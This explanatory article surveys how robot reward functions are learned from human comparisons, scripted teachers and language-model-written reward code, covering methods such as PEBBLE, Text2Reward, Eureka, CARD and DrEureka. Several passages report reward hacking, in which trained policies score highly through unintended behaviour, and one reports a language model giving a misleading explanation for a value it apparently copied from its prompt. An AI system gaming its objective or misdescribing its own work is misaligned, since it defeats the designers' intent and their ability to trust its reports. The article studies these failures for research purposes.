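# Learning robot rewards without human feedback: what language models can supply and what still needs human preferences

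## What is a reward function, and why have robots learned it from people?

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. A rule called the reward function gives each step a number, and a training algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but a kitchen robot has no built-in score, so somebody has to supply a reward function. For skills that are hard to put into a formula, researchers have often learned one by asking people which of two attempts was better. More recently they have tried language models, which can write reward code or compare the attempts themselves. How much human work this saves depends on what the people were contributing.

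### One arm, one drawer

Suppose a simulated robot arm is in front of a cabinet with a closed drawer. At every time step, the controller receives a state, which consists of the joint angles, the positions of the gripper and the handle, and how far the drawer is open. It then outputs an action, here a small movement of the joints. The policy is the learned controller that picks an action for each state, usually a neural network. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, either as states and actions or as a video.

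The reward function gives a number to each step of the trajectory, and the return is the sum of these numbers. Most algorithms discount future rewards slightly, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ just under 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return and uses no other information about what the robot should do with the drawer.

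The obvious reward is 1 when the drawer is open and 0 otherwise. This is easy to write but often fails, because an untrained arm flails, never opens the drawer and scores 0 every time, so the algorithm has nothing to improve on. Engineers therefore add partial credit for getting near the handle, touching it and pulling. Partial credit needs measurements, which are readily available in a simulator but require extra equipment in the real world. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists what earlier projects had to install: accelerometers to detect a door opening, thermal cameras to follow a liquid being poured, and motion capture to track objects.

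Partial credit also needs weights, and a bad weight can ruin the task. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps, and the arm earns 1 point for every step in which it touches the handle, plus 0.02 points per step for each centimetre the drawer stands open. An arm that just holds the handle earns 100 points. An arm that grips the handle for 40 steps, pulls the drawer open by 20 cm and then loses its grip earns only 64, with 40 for touching the handle and 0.4 × 60 = 24 for the open drawer (ignoring the moments when the drawer is moving). If the second weight were 0.1 instead, the arm that opens the drawer would earn 160. Changing that one weight determines whether the arm learns to open the drawer or just to hold the handle.

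A robot can earn high reward through behaviour its designer did not want, which is called reward hacking. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (Zeng, Mu and Shao, 2024) describes a simulated arm whose reward for reaching was high compared with its reward for pulling. The policy settled into keeping contact with the handle, because a clumsy pull tended to break contact and lower the reward. Reward hacking also occurs with expert-written rewards. In the PEBBLE experiments, a simulated two-legged robot called Walker, trained on a standard benchmark's own reward, reached the maximum score while walking on one leg.

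For some tasks it is hard even to start writing a reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors and nobody knows which. A person could demonstrate the task instead, but demonstrations take a lot of effort, and most people can't control a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman body. It is easier to recognise a well-scrambled egg, and preference-based reinforcement learning relies on people's ability to make such judgements.

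### Learning the reward from comparisons

The method runs as a loop:

1. The current policy makes a number of attempts, and the software cuts short clips out of the trajectories.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or says that they can't compare them (in which case the software drops the pair).
3. The software fits a reward model, a neural network that outputs a reward for each step, so that the clips people preferred get the higher totals.
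4. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy against the reward model. The improved policy produces new clips, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds and asked them to compare the clips, because people gave comparisons much more consistently than absolute scores. Collecting labels throughout training also mattered. When they collected all the labels at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy reached situations the labels didn't cover. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally could go on indefinitely.

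Step 3 needs a bridge between rewards, which are numbers, and answers, which are choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the returns of two clips, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

The constant β, called the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably the chooser picks the option with the higher return. The wider assumption, that people choose better options with exponentially higher probability but still make mistakes, is called Boltzmann rationality. Suppose clip A has a return of 2.0, clip B has a return of 1.0, and β is 0.9, the value that Zeng and colleagues use. Then exp(1.8) is about 6.05, exp(0.9) is about 2.46, and the probability that the chooser prefers A is 6.05 / (6.05 + 2.46), or about 0.71. For the same two clips, this probability is 0.5 at β = 0 and above 0.99 at β = 5, and it approaches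 1 as β grows without limit.

Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 102 and 101 give the same 0.71. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Fitting then uses the formula to estimate the unknown rewards from the known labels. For each label, the software computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.34 if the person chose A and 1.24 if they chose B. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the total penalty over all labels.

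People don't fit the formula perfectly. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the difference in reward between two clips grows, but a tired labeller can still hit the wrong key on an obvious pair. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer was random.

### From 700 labels to 20,000

In the 2017 experiments on eight simulated robot tasks, a learner that never saw the true reward performed nearly as well with 700 comparisons from a person as ordinary reinforcement learning did with the true reward. Most of the labellers were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took 3 to 5 seconds per answer. The researchers also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, with 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of their own time. Each curve for human feedback comes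 from a single run, so small differences between the curves don't mean much.

Four years later, PEBBLE cut the number of labels with two additions. First, before anyone labels anything, the robot explores on its own, earning an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips a person sees show varied behaviour rather than random twitching. Second, each time the reward model changes, the software recalculates the rewards for all stored experience, so the policy can keep learning from attempts made under an earlier version of the reward model. Lee and colleagues trained the same type of robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, and Walker to use both legs with 200. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and knew exactly what behaviour they wanted.

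Arm tasks turned out to require many more preference labels than walking tasks. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for preference-based methods that includes two walking tasks and two arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target. In its PEBBLE runs, the walking tasks had budgets of 500 to 2,000 labels, while the arm tasks had 10,000 or 20,000. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that puts a language model into the loop, cites the benchmark for the claim that even pressing a button takes over 10,000 comparisons. These budgets are what the experimenters allowed, not measured minimums, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the order of magnitude is still striking for such a simple task.

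Yu and colleagues attribute the problem to training the reward model from scratch. The model starts as a randomly initialised network with no concept of a button or of pressing. It has to learn everything about buttons from the labels, each of which carries at most a little over one bit of information about which clip was better.

### Many of the "people" are programs

The labels in B-Pref, including those for 20,000 clips of a robot pressing a button, come from scripted teachers, which are programs that look up the true reward of two clips and label which is higher. PEBBLE's benchmark results also use a scripted teacher, and people took part only in the separate demonstrations. Researchers use these programs because they label clips instantly, which makes it practical to repeat an experiment ten times and measure the outcome against a known target.

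The simplest scripted teacher is always right. B-Pref adds versions with particular human failings:

- one answers at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula with β = 1
- one flips 10% of its answers
- one gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning
- one skips pairs in which neither clip is any good
- one declares a tie when the two are close

Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested on the benchmark often performed poorly when the teacher gave wrong answers, as the random and flipping teachers did. Ties and skipped pairs did not cause the same harm, and on a hard four-legged walking task they led to better results than perfect labels.

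Few researchers have checked whether any of these programs resembles a person. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple did so in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They trained Walker to stand, walk and run, once with a perfect scripted teacher and once with a crowd, taking the majority vote of 50 people on every pair. The two kinds of policy performed almost identically until the last of ten rounds of labelling, then diverged. Over the rest of training, the crowd's policies for standing reached 61% of the return of a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 96% for the scripted teacher's. The figures were 80% and 91% for walking, and 53% and 60% for running.

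After the first round, by contrast, the crowd's labels had produced the better policies on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people are good at telling a promising early attempt from a hopeless one but struggle once both clips look nearly right, while a program can still measure very small differences. That is plausible, and it means that scripted labels exaggerate a method's performance most late in training, when a robot goes from roughly right to right. Three tasks with one simulated body is thin evidence, but most papers make no such direct comparison.

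Zhang, Lan and Zhao, who propose a language model as the labeller, observe that most work in the field still assumes a scripted teacher with privileged access to a predefined reward. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) models 30 scripted users that give different weights to factors like posture and energy use, and leaves real people to future work.

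A scripted teacher needs a true reward function, so it exists only for tasks where somebody has already written one, and those tasks didn't need preference learning. This is fine for comparing algorithms, but the results under "human preferences" in a table may well come from comparisons generated by a hand-written reward function.

### What the labels would cost

In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) measured about 7 seconds per answer when volunteers compared videos of a walking robot. Yu and colleagues gave the older preference-based methods at most 15,000 comparisons. At 7 seconds each, one person would need a little over 29 hours of continuous work to answer them all. At the 3 to 5 seconds that the 2017 contractors took, it would be between 12 and 21 hours.

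Twenty-nine hours of labelling is tolerable for one skill. Christiano and colleagues estimated that five hours costs about $36 at the US minimum wage, so 29 hours would cost about $210. But the cost recurs with every new skill. A hundred skills would take about 2,900 hours, roughly a year and a half of full-time work, not counting repeats of failed runs or extra labellers for a majority vote. The labeller also has to be available during training, because the useful questions are about clips that the latest policy has just produced.

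### Three places where human judgement gets in

Comparisons are the most visible human contribution, and most authors who call a method free of human feedback mean that it uses no human comparisons. People also put their judgement into a robot's reward in less visible ways, and in the drawer example there are three places to look for it.

The people who write the task description and the environment code can reveal a good deal about the task. Someone writes "open the drawer", decides that the simulator will report the position of the handle, names that variable, and chooses when an attempt ends. Christiano and colleagues noticed that standard robot simulations stop an attempt when the robot falls over, from which the learner can infer that falling matters even if it never sees a reward. They removed the early endings so that the comparisons would be the only guidance.

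A **task metric** is a measure of success written by people, such as "drawer open by 20 cm". It can be far too sparse to train on but still very useful for choosing between reward functions. A researcher can train a policy on each candidate reward function and keep the one whose policy opens the drawer most often. Nobody has to compare clips, but the result still depends on a person's definition of success.

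**Comparison labels** are judgements of which trajectory is better, and they may come from a person, a scripted teacher or a model.

A method can drop any one of these and keep the others. Zeng and colleagues describe their method as learning "in the absence of humans", and a language model does supply all the rankings. But a person still describes the task in a phrase or short sentence and lists the available observations. The method also uses a success rate to decide when to stop and when to change a reward that already agrees with the rankings. Scripted teachers are harder to classify, because no person labels anything but every label reflects the judgment of whoever wrote the true reward.

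## What does a language model already know about a physical task?

Unlike a reward model trained from scratch, a language model has been trained on a great deal of text describing buttons, drawers and cubes, and it can write some of that knowledge into a reward function before the robot has moved. This prior knowledge is what a pretrained model has before it receives any data or labels from the task.

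Zeng and Xu (2023), in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, drew this knowledge out in steps. They gave a model the sensor readings and functions of a simulated robot and named a skill, touching an object. The model first described the skill in words. It then picked the readings that matter, keeping the joint and object positions but dropping the joint velocities. Next it listed "Dos" and "Don'ts", and finally it wrote code, in which the don'ts can become penalties. Dropping the velocities is debatable, because one of Zeng and Xu's rules for touching a block is to slow down near it, and a reward that ignores velocity can't directly encourage that. *MLREF* (2026) also asks for variables before code, with a prompt that has the model list the useful state variables and forbids any reward code at that stage.

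### A reward for picking up a cube

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Text2Reward*, had GPT-4 write a complete reward function from a short instruction and a description of the simulator. For picking up a cube and moving it to a goal position, GPT-4's code comes down to four lines (simplified here, with distances in metres):

```python
reward  = -0.3 * gripper_to_cube         # reach: this distance should fall
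reward +=  0.2 if holding_cube else -0.2 # grasp: holding beats not holding
reward += -0.5 * cube_to_goal            # carry: this distance should fall
reward += -0.01 * sum_of_squares(action) # penalty for violent movements
```

The reward includes the steps of the task, the quantities that matter, the direction in which each should change, and a penalty for an obvious mistake. Some of this came from the prompt given to GPT-4, which listed the usual parts of a manipulation reward: the distance from gripper to object, the difference between the object's state and its goal, and a penalty on the robot's actions. The prompt also included a ready-made function that checks whether the gripper holds an object. Such help is normal. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes one prompt as common to methods of this kind, and the sample function in that prompt already takes an object position and a goal position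 as inputs.

The weights look much less convincing than the structure. Grasping the cube raises the reward by 0.4 per step, while bringing it 20 cm closer to the goal adds only 0.1. A policy that risks dropping the cube on the way may do better by holding it still. The benchmark's expert-written reward instead gives credit for carrying only once the gripper holds the cube, and adds a large bonus for finishing. GPT-4 wrote staged rewards like this when the prompt included a solved example from another task. Without the example, it mostly added all the terms together, even though the prompt recommended stages.

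### What the structure is worth in labels

Suppose a simulator reports 20 quantities, and each of them should rise, should fall or doesn't matter. That leaves 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible structures, so identifying the right one takes log2(3^20), or about 32 bits. A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit, so no labelling scheme could guarantee the right structure with fewer than 32 comparisons. Real answers carry less information. Someone who picks the better clip with probability 0.71, as in the earlier Bradley-Terry example, supplies at most 0.13 bits per answer, which raises the minimum to about 240 comparisons. The number used in practice is much higher because a reward network must also learn from the labels how to compute something like a distance, whereas a few lines of code can specify both the structure and that computation.

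This only helps if the code is right. A sign error makes the reward wrong at every step, so it can do more harm than one wrong label among hundreds.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, estimated roughly how many labelled examples a language model's prior knowledge can replace, though in games and not on robots. GPT-3 supplied the reward directly instead of writing code to compute it. A program turned the outcome of each game into text, GPT-3 judged whether the behaviour met the user's objective, and its yes or no became a reward of 1 or 0. In a negotiation over books, hats and balls, GPT-3 saw three example negotiations, each with a short explanation of why it did or didn't count as, say, stubborn. A conventional model trained on labelled negotiations needed hundreds more examples to match GPT-3's accuracy. In a simpler game about splitting money, where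 GPT-3 saw a single example, removing the explanation cut its accuracy by about 32% on average.

When a language model only answers yes or no at the end of an attempt, the robot gets no partial credit, and the system has to keep querying the model during training. Reward code avoids both problems because the model writes it once and the simulator runs it at every step.

### The numbers are the weak part

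Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, tried the code route with GPT-4, a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand. Every reward had the same form:

R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the gap between a quantity and its target, such as the torso's height minus the desired height, n converts the gap to a non-negative number, and wᵢ is a weight. People wrote the list of available terms and set default weights that gave the terms similar magnitudes. GPT-4 chose the terms and targets by completing a written template of the motion and then turning the result into code. A planning algorithm recomputed the robot's movements at every step, so there was no policy to train. The system handled 90% of 17 tasks, compared with 50% for a baseline in which GPT-4 combined ready-made movement skills.

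Some of the knowledge came from the template, which for the arm begins with what the palm should move close to. When the researchers removed the template and asked for an open drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle.

For a moonwalk by the four-legged robot, the model set the target height of the torso to 0.3 m. When asked why, it replied that the value was arbitrary and should depend on the robot's design, as Zeng and colleagues report. The human-written prompt in *Language to Rewards* gives 0.3 m as the default, and also as the torso's height when the robot stands on four legs. It gives 0.65 m for standing upright on two legs, which is what the user wanted in the published moonwalk demonstration. If the model was working from that prompt, it probably copied somebody's measurement and then explained its origin poorly. General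 knowledge about moonwalking doesn't include the leg length of a particular robot. The demonstration also exposed a gap in the model's knowledge of the movement's structure, since the user had to explain that a moonwalk goes backwards while the feet swing as if walking forwards.

Text2Reward contains a similar case of copying. With a solved example in its prompt, GPT-4 wrote a cube-moving reward that worked better than the expert's. It had the same structure but different weights, with 2.25 for success and 0.25 for a grasp where the expert had 5 and 1. The expert's reward for a related task, lifting a cube, uses exactly 2.25 and 0.25, and GPT-4's lifting reward has the 5 and 1 from the expert's cube-moving reward. The software puts the most similar solved task into the prompt, so GPT-4 very likely took the numbers from there. Xie and colleagues instead take this result as a sign that language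 models can also tune the weights.

One response is to stop asking the model for numbers. *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), designed for the video game Minecraft, sets the scale of the reward outside the model so that the model can focus on the situations the code must cover. Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) went further in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*. Their model writes only a function that measures progress on each part of the task and states whether each measure should rise or fall. Software sorts the progress values into bins and gives a bonus proportional to 1/√n for reaching a bin that the robot has visited n times. The hundredth visit to a bin therefore gives a tenth of the bonus for the first, so the robot keeps moving towards levels of progress it has rarely reached.

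On 20 simulated tasks for two robot hands, this method succeeded 59% of the time on average. It beat *Eureka* (2023), which searches over complete reward functions using training results, by 4%, with 4 training runs per task instead of 80. It beat the expert-written rewards by 13%. Using the progress measures directly as a reward worked less well, so the counting helped. Structure without weights was enough here, with some human help. People wrote a small library of helper functions, the training signal included the benchmark's own reward for success, and the researchers kept the best of the four policies by success rate.

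### How good is one-shot code?

Text2Reward dropped the fixed list of terms and let GPT-4 write any Python code. Running the code and returning error messages to GPT-4 cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the resulting policies matched or beat the success rate and learning speed of policies trained on expert-written rewards. The comparison favoured the expert rewards, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for them and used the same settings for GPT-4's rewards.

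The method also allows optional rounds of human correction. A person watches a video of the trained robot, looks at the learning curve and types a comment, without seeing any code. GPT-4 then revises the reward and training starts again. When the first draft of the reward came from a prompt with an example, two rounds raised the success rate for stacking one cube on another from zero to nearly 100%. Drafts written without an example improved less. The evidence is thin because it rests on three samples and the researchers gave the feedback themselves.

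In another case, the instruction was to make a four-legged robot lie down, and the robot lay the wrong way up. The user then specified which way up it should be. More knowledge about lying down wouldn't have helped, because the instruction allowed either position.

Those results come from the GPT-4 of 2023. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested newer models, mostly on small grid worlds in which an agent must find keys and open doors. With a basic prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 still made errors of scale. One of its rewards paid 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and collect the payments, succeeding about 5% of the time. The model also misread the simulator's interface, for instance by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. A fuller prompt, which described the whole interface and warned about common mistakes, eliminated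 the interface errors that the researchers could check for automatically. These were the average success rates with that prompt and a single attempt at the reward:

| Model | Key, door and goal on an 8×8 grid | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% | 63% |

A better model and a better description both help, but the quality of a single draft still varies widely. When Wang and colleagues trained agents on ten rewards that Haiku had written for the 8×8 grid from the basic prompt, success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 points, compared with 0.3 for ten training runs on a single reward. The study tested robot arms on only two reaching tasks, with Haiku and the basic prompt. Haiku's rewards did about as well as hand-written ones on both, but success rates on the harder task were low, at 7.5% for Haiku's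 rewards and 8% for the hand-written ones. These experiments don't show how well the newest models write rewards for grasping or assembly in one attempt.

### Is the model reciting the answer?

The expert rewards for popular benchmarks are public, so they may be in a language model's pretraining data. Eureka's software strips any reward code from the simulator's source before showing it to the model, and Text2Reward never retrieves the task's own expert solution as an example. Neither step removes what the model may have memorized in pretraining. That hardly matters to someone who only wants a benchmark task solved, but it matters a lot for a robot whose task isn't online, because the model would have no published reward to recall.

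New tasks provide the most direct evidence. Text2Reward included six movements for simulated legged robots for which Xie and colleagues had no expert reward for comparison. The researchers judged from video that the policies succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts. Two of the six movements were forms of moving forward, which the simulators' standard rewards already encourage. The other four (a front flip, a back flip, lying down and waving a leg) are harder to explain as recitation. GPT-4's unaided cube reward also suggests that the model was not reciting, since a recited copy of the expert's code would have included the expert's stages and weights.

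Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 to pick outcomes that met an objective, such as fairness, in classic games like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Stating the objective improved its accuracy by 48% with the usual pairing of moves and payoffs, and by 36% after the researchers scrambled the pairing. Familiarity with the games seems to have helped, but most of the gain remained after scrambling.

The obvious test for robots would be to rename the simulator's variables and see whether the reward gets worse. Nobody appears to have published that test for reward code, and work on general programming suggests that the result would be hard to interpret. *When Names Disappear* (2025) found that renaming sharply reduced how often models reproduced memorised outputs, but also made them worse at predicting what the code does, even though its behaviour hadn't changed. A worse reward could therefore mean that the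 model had relied on memorised code, or that it no longer understood what the variables meant. The second is a serious possibility for rewards, because the model learns what a number measures from a name like "drawer handle position".

A good score after renaming wouldn't be conclusive either. *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks* (Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues, 2025) found that models still solved well-known programming and mathematics problems after the text was garbled until people could no longer read it. The models did not do this with problems published after their training data ended.

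A cleaner test would keep the names readable and use a task and simulator that were made public after the model's training cutoff. If the model succeeded, it could not be reciting that task's reward. It may still have read the general recipe for reaching, grasping and carrying many times, but that is the knowledge people want from it.

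## Can a model improve its reward code from training results alone?

One draft of a reward may work and the next may fail, so an obvious remedy is to write many drafts and keep the one that scores best on the task metric. *Eureka* automated this in 2023, using GPT-4 to revise the winning reward based on a written summary of the training results. It became a standard baseline, including for ICPL and for Zeng and colleagues' self-alignment method. Many of its successors try to make the search more efficient or to remove the need for a human-written metric.

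### The search loop

For each task, Eureka works as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the robot's observations. GPT-4 receives this code with a task description and some general tips.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Some of them crash, but for every task in the study at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. The software trains one policy on each working reward.
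4. The task metric scores the policies, and the software keeps the reward that produced the best one.
5. The software summarises that policy's training in text. The summary, called reward reflection, lists the task metric and the value of every term in the reward at intervals during training.
6. GPT-4 receives the winning reward with its summary and writes the next 16.

A five-round search takes 80 training runs. The researchers ran five searches per task and kept the best result, so a reported reward could draw on 400 training runs. One search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

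GPT-4 gets the summary because the metric alone doesn't show what went wrong. An arm that never opens the drawer scores 0 whether it flails in the air or holds the handle without pulling. In the second case, GPT-4 can see from the value of each term that the touching term is at its maximum while the pulling term has barely changed. The prompt also includes rules of thumb for reading the summary. GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop a term that hardly changes during training, and rewrite the whole reward if success stays near zero. These rules build some human expertise into the prompt, but they are the same for every task.

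The search selects rewards by their results, so it can keep odd code. For example, one published reward for a hand that turns an object includes a term named as a penalty on angular velocity. The penalty starts at a speed of 0.5 and is largest just above it. At a speed of 1.5, it is less than 1% of its peak, so it barely penalizes spinning the object fast.

### What "human-level" was measured against

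The experiments covered 29 simulated tasks and 10 types of robot. Nine were standard tasks such as running, balancing a pole and opening a cabinet, and the other 20 were for a pair of dexterous hands. Eureka's rewards reportedly outperformed the experts' on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. That count seems to include ties, because in the detailed results its rewards beat or matched the experts' on all nine standard tasks and 15 of the 20 tasks for hands.

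The human baseline was the reward function that ships with each benchmark task, written by the reinforcement learning researchers who designed the task. No expert got 400 training runs to improve on that reward. The comparison did favour the experts in one way, because Eureka's developers kept training settings that suited the expert rewards. "Human-level" here means the search beat published rewards at raising a given score. An engineer with the same computing budget might also have beaten those rewards.

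The reported average gain of 52% is also easy to misread. It comes from a normalised score:

score = (M − S) / |H − S|

M is the result with Eureka's reward, H is the result with the expert's reward, and S is the result of training directly on the task metric. If M, H and S are success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 1.5. This counts as a 50% gain, although the robot succeeds only a third more often than with the expert's reward. The researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, so that a few very large scores would not dominate the average.

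### The metric does the selecting

For every one of the 29 tasks, Eureka used a task metric that people had already written. The cabinet task counts as solved when the drawer's position exceeds 0.39. For the running humanoid, the metric is simply the forward distance gained, so it gives no credit for a stable or natural gait. (People who watched the videos mostly preferred a slower runner whose reward GPT-4 had revised from written human comments.)

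The metrics can matter more than the instructions. The official descriptions of all four door tasks appear to be reversed. The texts for DoorCloseInward and DoorCloseOutward describe opening a closed door, and the texts for DoorOpenInward and DoorOpenOutward describe closing an open one. For three of the four tasks, the published metric matches the name, not the text, so a reward that followed the text would have scored badly and the search would have discarded it. Without a metric, the software would have had to rely on a description that contradicts the task's name.

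Eureka needs no comparison labels, but it does need a reliable test of success. It suits skills that are easy to test but hard to write a reward for, such as spinning a pen. A program can check whether the pen has reached the next pose in a sequence, but few people could say how much to reward each finger's movements along the way. Eureka's developers first trained a policy for a simulated hand to turn the pen to random poses, then fine-tuned it with the same reward on a fixed sequence of poses. The fine-tuned policy could spin the pen for many cycles in a row, whereas a policy trained on the sequence from scratch couldn't finish one. For scrambling an egg, by contrast, somebody would first have to write a program that recognises a well-scrambled egg, which may be no easier than writing the reward.

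### How much does the feedback help?

The Eureka paper tested the training summary by removing the values of the separate reward terms, leaving GPT-4 with only the task metric at each checkpoint. The average normalised score fell by 28.6%. This test covered only the nine standard tasks, and the losses were larger for robots with many joints. In a second test, GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts without feedback. The best of these did worse than the result of two ordinary rounds of 16 drafts each.

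Newer evidence is less favourable to the detailed summary. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) puts 14 reward-design methods into a common framework called BIRD, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. The study switched 30 design choices on and off across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, and feedback on individual reward terms wasn't among them. The BIRD tasks used simpler robots and a much stronger model, which may need less help to diagnose a bad reward, so this result doesn't refute the 28.6% figure. But it suggests that the figure shouldn't be treated as a general estimate of how much such summaries help.

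The BIRD researchers also divided a fixed budget of 16 rewards in different ways, from one batch of 16 to 16 successive revisions of a single reward. The split made little difference on seven of ten arm tasks. On the other three, which were opening a drawer, inserting a peg, and picking up and placing an object, revision helped and the single batch did worst. They think later rounds mostly adjust weights and rarely change a reward's structure. This fits the pattern in one-shot rewards, where the structure is usually better than the numbers.

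The search doesn't converge on the expert's reward. Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert ones, and a few correlated negatively yet trained better policies. In the BIRD runs, the initial rewards were much closer to the expert's than random rewards are, but on the arm tasks they moved slightly further away over five rounds. Closeness to the expert's reward was also almost unrelated to the benchmark score. Many different rewards can evidently train the same skill, which makes the final test more important.

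### Rejecting a reward before training on it

Most of the compute used in the search goes to training policies on rewards that turn out to be bad. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a method meant to catch bad rewards earlier. GPT-4 writes one reward at a time. After the first training run, the software stores some trajectories and sorts them into successes and failures. It then rescores them with each revised reward and trains a new policy only if the successes generally score higher than the failures.

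In the earlier drawer example, with the low weight on opening, an attempt that just holds the handle averages 1.00 point per step, and one that opens the drawer averages 0.64. CARD would reject this reward without any training. With the higher weight, the successful attempt averages 1.60 and the reward passes. Averages are necessary because many simulators end an attempt as soon as it succeeds, so a failed attempt can collect more total points just by lasting longer. In the strict version of the check, the worst success must outscore the best failure, but Sun and colleagues accepted any reward that ordered the trajectories correctly at least 80% of the time. When a reward fails, GPT-4 receives the share of correct orderings and the details of two trajectories, then revises the reward.

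These are comparison labels, although no one makes them by hand. They come from the simulator's success flag, a human-written test of whether the task is done. The check also needs at least one success and one failure, so it has nothing to compare if the first policy never opens the drawer.

CARD did at least as well as the expert reward on 10 of 12 arm tasks, and better on three of those. With two rounds of revision, it trains at most three policies. It used about 14,000 tokens of model input and output per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. A third round of revision improved results on some of the harder tasks but made them considerably worse on two others. In the BIRD comparison, CARD used about a tenth as many simulator steps as the other methods. It did worse than they did, but by less than the difference in computing would suggest.

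A check like this is useful only if some rewards fail it. During development, BIRD tested whether each reward gave a higher score to an expert's demonstration than to random movements, but dropped the test because it rejected none of roughly 600 candidates. Claude Opus 5 evidently doesn't make mistakes that crude on these tasks, so a useful check now has to separate near misses from successes, as CARD's does.

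### From the simulator to a real robot

A reward that works in simulation can still be useless on hardware. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) used plain Eureka to train a four-legged robot to run at 2 metres per second, but when they ran the policy on the real machine, the robot's measured speed was 0. A simulated robot can score well by overworking its motors or moving in unnatural ways, and nothing in Eureka's metric discouraged that.

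DrEureka makes three changes. The prompt now includes instructions for safe, smooth and stable movement, so GPT-4 has to balance these against speed when it designs the reward. The software then varies one physical property of the simulator at a time, such as friction or motor strength, and records the range over which the policy still works. Finally, GPT-4 chooses which properties to vary within those ranges, and by how much, while the final policy trains. This last technique, called domain randomisation, helps because a policy that works in many slightly inaccurate simulators is more likely to work in the real world.

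| Setup on the real robot | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | 0.00 |
| Human-designed reward and randomisation | 1.32 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 randomisation settings | 1.66 |
| DrEureka, best of the 16 | 1.83 |
| DrEureka without the measured ranges | 0.09 |

The last row shows that GPT-4's general knowledge of physics was not enough. Without the measured ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero, and many tripped the robot's motor protection. The comparison with the human design slightly favors DrEureka, because the human-designed policy had learned to run at a range of speeds and the test used only one.

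The method also worked on a robot hand that rotates a cube without seeing it. The best DrEureka policy turned the cube almost three times as far in 20 seconds as the human-designed one, though the average DrEureka policy dropped it sooner. DrEureka also trained a robot to walk on a yoga ball, a new task for which no expert reward existed. The robot stayed on the ball for about 15 seconds on average in the lab, where it was loosely strapped to a person for safety, and for over four minutes outdoors.

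People still had to write the safety instruction and the task metric, and run all 16 policies on the real robot to learn which was best. Ma and colleagues list the lack of a way to choose among policies before deployment as a limitation. This limitation is serious for any robot that can break itself or hurt somebody during the tests.

### Better search, same test

Much of the later work keeps the metric and changes the search method. RF-Agent arranges rewards in a tree and decides which branch to develop next. R^2E (2026) has some copies of the model explore while others refine. EvoNav (2026) applies evolutionary search to robots moving through crowds, starting from a simplified version of an existing reward and combining the strengths of different candidates. MLREF reuses pieces of earlier rewards, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the code.

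It isn't clear that the added complexity helps much. BIRD compared six published methods using the same model and, except for CARD, the same budget of 40 training runs. The strongest was REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards. The original REvolve ranked rewards by human preferences, but the BIRD version used benchmark scores. No other method was consistently better than the rest. The choices that clearly helped were simple ones, such as keeping the policy from the point in training where the reward it was trained on peaked, instead of the final policy.

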